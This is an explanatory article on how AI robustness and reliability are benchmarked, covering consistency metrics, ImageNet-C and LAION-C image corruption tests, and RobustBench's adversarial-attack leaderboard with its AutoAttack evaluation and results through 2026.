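# Benchmarking the robustness and reliability of AI systems on shared datasets, and the limits of such tests

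## What robustness, reliability and a benchmark are

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a set procedure and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The items may be photographs to label, questions to answer or tasks to carry out on a computer. Most benchmarks measure capability, which is what a system can do under normal conditions, by average accuracy, the share of items the system gets right. Some measure robustness, which is how well performance holds up when inputs or surroundings differ from the normal test conditions. Others measure reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system performs over repeated use.

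### Robustness and reliability

Suppose a shop uses an AI system to handle refund requests, and the system gets 90 of 100 test requests right. Someone then rewords the same requests without changing what the customers want, and the system gets only 80 right. The drop shows a lack of robustness. The rewording is a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to an input or environment that should leave the right answer unchanged.

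Suppose the shop runs the original 100 requests every morning. The system gets about 90 right each time, but a different ten fail each day. This makes it unreliable, but its accuracy score doesn't show that, because a rival product that fails the same ten requests every morning also scores 90%. The shop can have staff handle the ten requests the rival fails and leave the rest to the machine. It can't do this with the first system, because nobody knows which requests will fail. If each request has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any given day, its chance of succeeding five days in a row is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

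Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same point about real AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a database. A targeted remedy is possible when an agent keeps failing the same tasks, but not when its failures shift from task to task. Rewording test questions also affects real models. *perturber* (2026), which presents a software tool for making controlled changes to test questions, cites Romanou and colleagues, who found that such changes cut language models' accuracy by up to 12%. In 63% of cases, a single change reversed the ranking of two models.

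Robustness and reliability mean little until they are specified. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, distinguish "robustness of what" (which aspect of performance should stay stable) from "robustness to what" (which changes the system has to withstand). The answers depend on the use, since deliberate attacks are a serious worry for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to a forecast of how a virus will spread. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, want each claim to be testable, for instance that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy under a stated level of noise. They also warn that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to others, so a classifier that copes with noise may still fail in fog.

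According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. The definition of failure is easy to overlook. In the refund example, a reply in the wrong format and a payment to the wrong customer each count as one error out of 100, though the shop would be unlikely to treat them as equally serious.

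Authors also disagree about how the two words relate. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, defines them separately. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, while robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues make robustness a part of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety. Their overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because a good average can hide a rare disaster. *Plex* (2022), an earlier paper on large pretrained models, also counts robust generalisation as one component of reliability.

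The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* do the reverse and place reliability under technical robustness and safety. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses robustness in a narrower sense, tied to resilience under adversarial conditions, when somebody is trying to make the system fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) that much of the literature treated "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing.

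The choice makes little substantive difference, though readers of a "reliability score" need to know whether it already includes robustness. From here on, robustness and reliability refer to separate properties, as defined in the opening paragraph. A system can therefore have one without the other, and it can be highly capable in either case.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic method of benchmarking as splitting data into a training set and a test set, letting developers do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. Such contests began as a tool for funding decisions, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and became the dominant way of judging machine-learning models.

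In a test of school mathematics, the items are the questions, each with an official answer. The protocol is the full procedure for running the test: how the evaluator words the instructions, whether the model may use a calculator or the web, how many attempts it gets, and how a grader decides that an answer matches. The metric turns the graded answers into a number, usually average accuracy, though someone worried about rare disasters might prefer a worst-case figure. A leaderboard lists these numbers for many models. Where an item has no single right answer, the grader is often another language model with written marking instructions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check a sample of that model's marks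 against human judgement. The guide calls a set of test tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a "benchmark".

Sharing all of this makes two results comparable. If one laboratory tests its model on lightly blurred photographs and another uses heavy fog, their accuracy figures cannot be meaningfully compared. In research on language models, each study tends to program its own typos and rewordings, and *perturber* points out that even small differences between these programs leave the resulting robustness numbers not directly comparable. Its remedy is a standard set of 68 changes, each with a fixed definition. A common dataset also guards against researchers choosing corruptions after seeing the results and selecting those their new model happens to tolerate. Hendrycks and Dietterich cited the need to prevent such cherry-picking and moving of goalposts as a reason for building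 a standard set.

It is less obvious how much of the protocol has to be identical. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that instructions can differ. A prompt that suits one model can understate another's ability, so an evaluator who wants to know the best each model can do may tune the prompt for each. Tuning is riskier in a robustness test because it can hide sensitivity to wording, which may be what the evaluator wants to measure.

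NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for benchmark evaluation were "only beginning to emerge", in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice inviting comments on draft guidance. It has since started to host its own tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a service that runs models on data their developers never see, with common metrics and scoring. The service's leaderboard will show the dataset, task, model, metric and score, with a measure of uncertainty because a small gap between two models may be due to chance.

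### Four kinds of test

Benchmarks of robustness and reliability differ most in what they vary between measurements. The four main approaches are random corruption, worst-case change, newly collected data and repeated runs.

In a random corruption test, the benchmark's makers damage ordinary inputs in ways not aimed at a particular model. They might add noise, blur or artificial snow to photographs, or typos to text. They can also reword text, as long as nobody picks the rewordings to defeat the model under test. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and a corruption *c* from a set, the score is the probability that *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*, averaged over the images and corruptions. Ideally, each corruption would be weighted by how often it occurs in the world. In practice, the makers choose the set, so how realistic the average is depends on their choice.

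A worst-case test counts an image as correct only if *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every permitted change δ, where "permitted" usually means that the size of δ stays below a small limit. The threat model states what an attacker may change and may know about the model, and a worst-case score has no meaning without one. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, which is average-case performance, from adversarial robustness, which is worst-case performance on small changes that an attacker tailors to the classifier. A model may perform well under a good deal of random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern computed to fool it. Testers cannot try every permitted change, so they usually search with the strongest attack they have, and a better attack developed later can lower the score of a model that has not changed.

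Both of these methods alter existing items, while the third approach collects new ones. It addresses distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets later. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic when somebody has edited existing images to produce it, and natural when the images are unmodified. Natural shifts include changes in lighting, in the types of object and in the composition of scenes, and no one can write them down as a formula. They are closer to what a deployed system will face, but harder to interpret, because a lower score on new photographs may only mean that the photographs are harder or wrongly labelled. Taori and colleagues therefore used datasets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. They also cited an experiment in which human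 accuracy was similar on an original test set and a later replication of it, which suggests that a model's lower score on the replication reflects a weakness in the model rather than harder images.

These three methods all give accuracy under changed conditions, but measuring robustness also requires accuracy under the original ones. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. They call A more robust because it loses only five points and B loses 14, even though B does better on the shifted test. One simple measure is the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, which is accuracy under the change divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. The ratio is about 0.94 for A and 0.84 for B. A buyer who expects only shifted photographs would still do better with B,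 by one point, so anyone choosing a system needs to know its accuracy as well as how much that accuracy changes.

The fourth approach is to repeat runs. The tester gives the same system the same task several times under the same conditions and counts how often the outcome differs. Outcomes can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider's computers batch requests together.

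The property tested here is consistency, or whether repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share *p* of successful runs and compute (2*p* − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many mornings, the rival refund product would score 1 and the shop's own system 0.64, though both have 90% accuracy. A product that failed every request would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

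A reliable system is consistent, and its users can foresee when it will fail. A common way to test the second property is to collect the system's stated confidence along with each answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. A well-calibrated system can be useful even when it is often wrong, because its users know when to check.

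### How a score can mislead

Even a well-run benchmark can give a false picture once it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score near its maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation depends on both the test and the models being compared, so a benchmark that cannot rank the leading systems may still be useful for comparing small or older ones.

Coverage is the share of the relevant tasks, conditions and failures that a benchmark tests. A test made up of refund requests from polite customers writing in English has poor coverage if half the real customers are angry and write in Spanish. The score may still be accurate for the requests in the test.

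Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data or in sources it can access during the test. Researchers traditionally kept training and test data separate, but developers now train language models on much of the public web, where benchmarks are often published. An agent with a browser may also look up the answers during the test.

A label error is a wrong or ambiguous official answer to a benchmark item. A system that gives the right answer can then be marked wrong, and if it was confident, its good calibration looks like overconfidence. Label errors can also lower the highest score a system can get by answering correctly, so a score of 97% may already be the maximum.

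A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. A "reasoning" test that models can pass by recalling similar problems lacks construct validity, even if its labels are accurate and it has many items. The question often comes up with robustness and reliability benchmarks because their names are usually broader than the few changes or repeated runs that produced the score.

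## Corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C and LAION-C

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For much of the 2010s, researchers judged progress in computer vision by how accurately a classifier labeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a digitally corrupted version of those images, which became the standard test of how accurately classifiers label poor-quality images. Developers now train on different data, but the test hasn't changed, so a good score is harder to interpret.

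### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption. Three add noise like that caused by poor light, the physics of light itself or errors in digital data. Four blur the picture, as an unfocused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a rapid zoom would. Another four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight. The last four alter the contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG file. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions, and the whole set has 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruptions vary randomly, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

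Hendrycks and Dietterich did not cover worst-case image changes. They let developers train on almost any data but discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions, because a model trained on those will look more robust than it is. They supplied four other corruptions for tuning, such as spatter on the lens.

Scoring takes some care because the corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog often hides an object, while a change in brightness usually leaves it visible. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare every model with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Let E₁ to E₅ be the model's error rates on one corruption at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ AlexNet's. The corruption error is then

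CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average corruption error over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Suppose a hypothetical model mislabels 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of the images as fog thickens, while AlexNet mislabels 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The model's corruption error for fog is 200/395, or about 51%, so it makes roughly half as many mistakes as AlexNet.

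A model can get a low mCE just by being good at classifying photographs in general. To isolate the effect of the damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each model's error on the clean photographs, E₀ and A₀:

Relative CE = (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5E₀) / (A₁ + … + A₅ − 5A₀).

Suppose the invented model mislabels 15% of clean photographs and AlexNet 45%. The relative corruption error is (200 − 75)/(395 − 225) = 125/170, or about 74%. Fog adds almost three-quarters as many percentage points to this model's error rate as to AlexNet's, even though the model makes only about half as many mistakes on foggy photographs.

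Progress between 2012 and 2019 looked very different on the two measures. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an error of 23.9% on clean photographs, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that nearly all of the improvement in mCE came from better general accuracy.

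The relative measure is also flawed, because a weak model has less accuracy to lose. Under impulse noise, AlexNet mislabelled 92.3% of the images, and the published ratios imply that ResNet-50 mislabelled about 77%. ResNet-50 lost about 53 percentage points from its clean score and AlexNet lost 49, so ResNet-50 counts as less robust on this measure, although it labelled about three times as many noisy images correctly. "Barely changed" fairly describes only how much accuracy the networks lost.

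Some other networks of the time did better than ResNet-50 on both measures. The much larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%. DenseNet-121 had an mCE of 73.4% and a relative mCE of 92.8%, even though it was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs. ImageNet-C could therefore reveal differences that clean accuracy did not. Far stronger networks have since replaced all of these models.

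### Training that resembles the test

Developers can improve their ImageNet-C scores without a new network by using data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. They usually leave out the 15 test corruptions, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is too weak. In a small demonstration, they trained some networks on shifted, sheared or rotated images and others on images with altered colours. They tested all the networks on motion blur, which hadn't been used in training. Only the geometric changes helped, and they helped a lot. This is probably because the training method laid several altered copies on top of each other, and overlapping shifted copies look like blur.

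To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues fed altered images to a neural network and recorded how each alteration changed its internal features. They calculated the distance between a test corruption and the most similar of 100,000 sampled training alterations. The closest sample matters more than the average one because a network can learn to handle a corruption from few examples. In one experiment, error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it. The researchers compared 512 augmentation schemes on a dataset of small images. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, schemes closer to the corruption tended to give lower error on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

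If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They set the severities so that a normally trained ResNet-50 did about equally well on both sets. The table gives average error rates, not divided by AlexNet's errors.

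| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

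Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix blends several ordinary transformations. Patch Gaussian matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the new set it lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. Five networks that did not depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new set is not simply harder. Some of the robustness was therefore real, but results on ImageNet-C alone were not enough to determine how much.

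The results also depend on which few corruptions the benchmark's makers chose. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, hardly better than the 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C has millions of images but only 15 types of corruption, which makes it a very small test of whether a training method generalises across types. They recommend holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four spare corruptions from 2019 are too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

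### What web-scale training data changed

ImageNet-C was designed for models trained mostly on clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on images collected from across the web. OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, was trained on 400 million images paired with text. Collections like this include grainy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, so developers can unintentionally expose a model to the test corruptions during training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that good ImageNet-C scores once showed that a model could cope with unfamiliar corruptions, but that these newer models' scores may reflect familiarity with them.

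Evidence suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes an experiment that removed the training images most similar to those in common test sets derived from ImageNet. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy on those tests and still did far better than comparable models trained on ImageNet. However, the experiment compared whole images, so the remaining ones may still contain plenty of blur and noise.

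A high ImageNet-C score from a web-trained model is ambiguous because the model may have seen similar corruptions in its training images. This matters little if a camera system only needs to work in fog, since a model that learned about fog from the web is good enough. But the score is a poor guide to how the model will handle a kind of damage that nobody anticipated.

### How LAION-C works

Li and colleagues built LAION-C for the second purpose. Its name comes from LAION, a family of web-scraped image datasets, but its photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. The researchers designed six artificial distortions, each with five levels of intensity, that they expected to be rare even on the web. For each distortion, the table shows the highest accuracy among the 18 models with listed scores and the highest among the human participants.

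| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured lines | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and displaces the colour channels | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 98.6% | 63.4% |
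| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |

People cannot easily choose among 1,000 classes in an experiment, so LAION-C has only 16, such as dog, boat and chair. Random guessing would give about 6% accuracy. To avoid ambiguous labels, the researchers removed photographs that showed objects from more than one class. With 273 photographs per class, six distortions and five intensities, the set has 131,040 images. The researchers chose this size so that a difference of 3% between two models would be statistically significant.

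Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C differs more from web training data than ImageNet-C does. One is a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, which easily turned up similar pictures. The search shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions are on the web, but not how common they are. It also doesn't test whether LAION-C's corruptions are absent, and similar images, such as photo mosaics and glitch art, do exist online.

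Model scores levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, while scores on LAION-C were lower and more spread out. Difficulty is an indirect sign of novelty, because a distortion can also be hard when it destroys the information needed to recognise the object. The geometric shapes, for example, cover about 62% of the object at the lowest intensity and 93% at the highest. To check that the task was possible, the researchers trained one large model on over 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Most of the distorted images therefore contain enough information, although those with the strongest mosaics and stickers may not.

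The most direct evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far apart two collections of images are. The researchers calculated it from numerical features that a CLIP model extracted from the images. LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40 from it. This supports their claim, at least to the extent that one model's features capture what makes an image unfamiliar.

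### What LAION-C found

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and they also tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. The best vision model, a large one called EVA, averaged 67.5%. A version of ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, though the two were less than nine points apart on ordinary ImageNet photographs. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both are now several generations old.

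The researchers present this wide spread as an advantage. For nine models trained on LAION data, they report a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on other common tests of this kind. LAION-C does separate models well, but the 27% figure probably overstates the differences between them. In the main results, the overall scores of 16 image classifiers have a standard deviation of only about 17 points, even though the group includes some very weak networks. The 27% figure seems to include the difference between easy and hard intensity levels.

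LAION-C also ranks models somewhat differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that reached at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six swaps order between them.

For the human comparison, 19 students in a dark room classified a total of 11,400 images. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The best human scores on the six distortions averaged 55.2%, and the average participant scored 47.0%. The best models scored close to people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and far above them on the other three distortions.

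This result makes the scores harder to interpret. At the highest intensities, stickers hide over 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models identify it from bits of background. A model that guesses "boat" from a visible strip of water is marked correct, but the same method would fail for a boat in a car park. The pattern of errors also suggests that models and people rely on different cues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the overlap between the images that models and people got wrong was no higher than about 0.45. LAION-C was not saturated in 2025, since the best model got about a third of the images wrong. But human performance no longer provides a target, and it is unclear whether a model that improves from 67% to 75% has become better at recognising objects or at using the background.

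The other weakness is that few deployed systems will encounter these distortions. Li and colleagues accept this in order to have novel distortions, and treat LAION-C as a stand-in for unexpected input in general. The 2021 results give some reason to doubt that it is one. If robustness carries over mainly between corruptions that look alike, a model that handles stickers and mosaics well may still fail with a scratched lens or low sun. Settling this would require comparing LAION-C scores with failures in actual use.

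LAION-C also depends on developers keeping its distortions out of their training data, as its makers ask. The images and evaluation code are public, and training on the distortions produces large gains, so a developer could greatly raise a model's score by ignoring the request.

### Results from late 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Back to Source* (2026) uses LAION-C's six distortions to test methods that adapt a model while it is in use. The paper uses LAION-C more as a source of distortions than as a way to rank models.

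ImageNet-C still appears to separate models better than Li and colleagues suggested. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image model that learns without human labels, compares nine large models. Their ImageNet-C scores, where lower is better, range from 19.6 for DINOv3 to 40.0 for the weakest model. SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs (89.1% against 88.4%) but scored much worse on ImageNet-C, at 30.0. Li and colleagues may have seen scores level off partly because they used 16 broad classes, which make the task easier than choosing among 1,000.

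Older web-trained models can still do badly. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP averages only 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 55.0% under changed brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. Such scores depend on the model version, the severity levels and any further training on ImageNet, so they are comparable across papers only when all of these match. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level because the damage often hides the object, which implies that some ImageNet-C errors are weak evidence of how robust a model is.

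Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed the approach of ImageNet-C in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, testing six CLIP and DINOv2 models with nine common image changes. They measured how far each change shifted a model's internal representation of an image, and judged the models generally not robust. Glass blur cut one ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4%. The size of the shift predicted the loss of accuracy quite well, so it can help estimate that loss without labelled images.

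Glass blur also impairs models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 49 types of image change, some of them taken from ImageNet-C. On a set of general questions about images, severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points across nine of the models, while mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, of up to 34 points, came from enlarging or warping images. Glass blur and elastic warping were both in the original ImageNet-C, so training on web images has not made models robust to all of its corruptions. Most mild changes did almost no harm, but software that resizes every image before the model receives it could cause one of the largest losses.

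## Image changes chosen to cause errors in RobustBench

In a worst-case test, an attacker alters each image to make a particular model fail, producing what researchers call an adversarial example. By 2020 researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, many proposing defences, but it was hard to tell which defences worked. In response, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard on which every defence is tested against the same attacks.

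### Why defences looked stronger than they were

A weaker attack makes a model look more robust, because every image on which the attack fails counts in the model's favour. The people who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and once it has withstood an attack, they may have little reason to look for a stronger one.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked 49 models from recent defence papers and got lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The developers of that model had restarted their own attack 180 times. Accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. One defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, and another from 31.4% to zero.

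Most of these attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats one step many times:

x_new = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))).

Here *L* measures how wrong the model is about image *x* with correct label *y*, and α is the step size. If a step changes the image more than is permitted, Proj brings it back within the limit. In what researchers call gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless, so the attack fails even though harmful changes still exist.

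A network can appear robust by accident. Croce and Hein describe a network so confident in its answers that the computer rounded almost every gradient to zero. One attack left its accuracy at 79.7%, barely below its 81.3% on clean images, while another reduced it to about 41%. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant made the standard attack far more effective without changing any of the network's answers.

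### The threat model and robust accuracy

The main RobustBench leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 test images. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. Under the benchmark's threat model, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Papers write this limit as 8/255. The attacker may alter every pixel and knows everything about the model, including its weights.

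Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every permitted change. An attack gives only an upper bound on this figure, since a better attack might cause errors on more images. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can alter the answer, but this bound is often much too low. For one network on the leaderboard, the proven lower bound is 32.24% and the upper bound from attacks is 32.64%, so the true value lies between them. However, the network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

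### AutoAttack and the rules of entry

RobustBench estimates robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses the standard measure of error, and the other uses a measure that scaling up a network's scores does not affect, so it works despite the kind of masking described above. The third attack searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

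Using four different attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. On the defence whose accuracy fell from 31.4% to zero, the first attack left accuracy at 89.5%, while the second caused an error on every image. None of the four needs tuning, so two people who test the same model should get nearly the same result. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

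A fixed set of attacks gives a fair result only for models on which those attacks can work. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of model:

- models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for instance because they round the input to coarse steps
- models that make random choices, so that the same image can get different labels
- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image, which makes gradients very expensive or impractical to compute.

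The RobustBench team thinks the excluded designs usually hinder gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness. It admits that the rule could bias the leaderboard, and promises to relax it if someone finds a reliable standard test for these models. Until then, the leaderboard excludes randomised defences, even effective ones. Developers must also publish a paper and, in most cases, provide the trained model so that the team can run the test itself.

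### One test for all, or an attack for each defence

The alternative to a standard test is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues built such attacks against 13 published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Almost all the original papers had also tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused one designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, only careful study of each defence, and they concluded that this work cannot be automated.

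One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, shows how much a score can depend on the attacker's effort. It keeps only the largest signals in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output change abruptly, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find changes that cause errors. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Square Attack, run from 30 random starts, reduced it to 7.4%. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%, though on a different network with the same defence.

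An adaptive attack therefore usually measures a model's robustness more accurately. But a low score may mean that the defence is weak, or only that a skilled attacker spent a long time on it, so scores from different attackers are hard to compare. RobustBench's website praises adaptive attacks but calls them very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. Croce and colleagues argue that a standard test is accurate enough for most models once the three problematic kinds of model are excluded.

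RobustBench also lets outsiders submit stronger attacks, and a second column on its leaderboard gives the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model. AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack uses no gradients and should rarely do better than attacks that do, so such a drop is a sign of gradient masking.

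The second column has proved necessary. In the four cases below, developers added a component to a model already on a leaderboard. One component, MeanSparse, simplifies a network's internal signals, and the other is a block based on differential equations. The third row comes from RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Addition | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
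|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equation block, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

AutoAttack showed a gain of one to five points for each of the four models. A better attack removed the whole gain and left each model slightly below where it had started. For the last model, the testers simply computed image changes that caused errors in the original network and applied them to the modified one. AutoAttack's automatic warning flags that entry but misses the three MeanSparse entries.

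The second column is also unfair, because a model keeps its AutoAttack score if nobody has tried other attacks on it. Small differences between the top models may partly reflect how much effort people have put into attacking each one.

### The best scores from 2020 to 2026

The leading entries all build on adversarial training, in which developers alter images during training to cause errors and teach the model to label the altered images correctly. The table tracks the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the second column.

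| Published | Best robust accuracy | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 59.53% | Additional photographs |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | Additional photographs |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Additional photographs |
| July 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic images |
| November 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images |
| July 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images |

The 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The lack of improvement since then mainly reflects a lack of new entries, and is weak evidence about what current methods could achieve.

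Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, also estimated how high the score could go. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their record model needed a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billion times fewer.

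Human accuracy is estimated at about 90% rather than 100% because some attacked images no longer clearly show the labelled object. The limit of 8 is supposed to be small enough that the right label never changes. To check this, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid for this reason. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people mistook what the attack had produced for the same wrong class as the model did. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90.5%.

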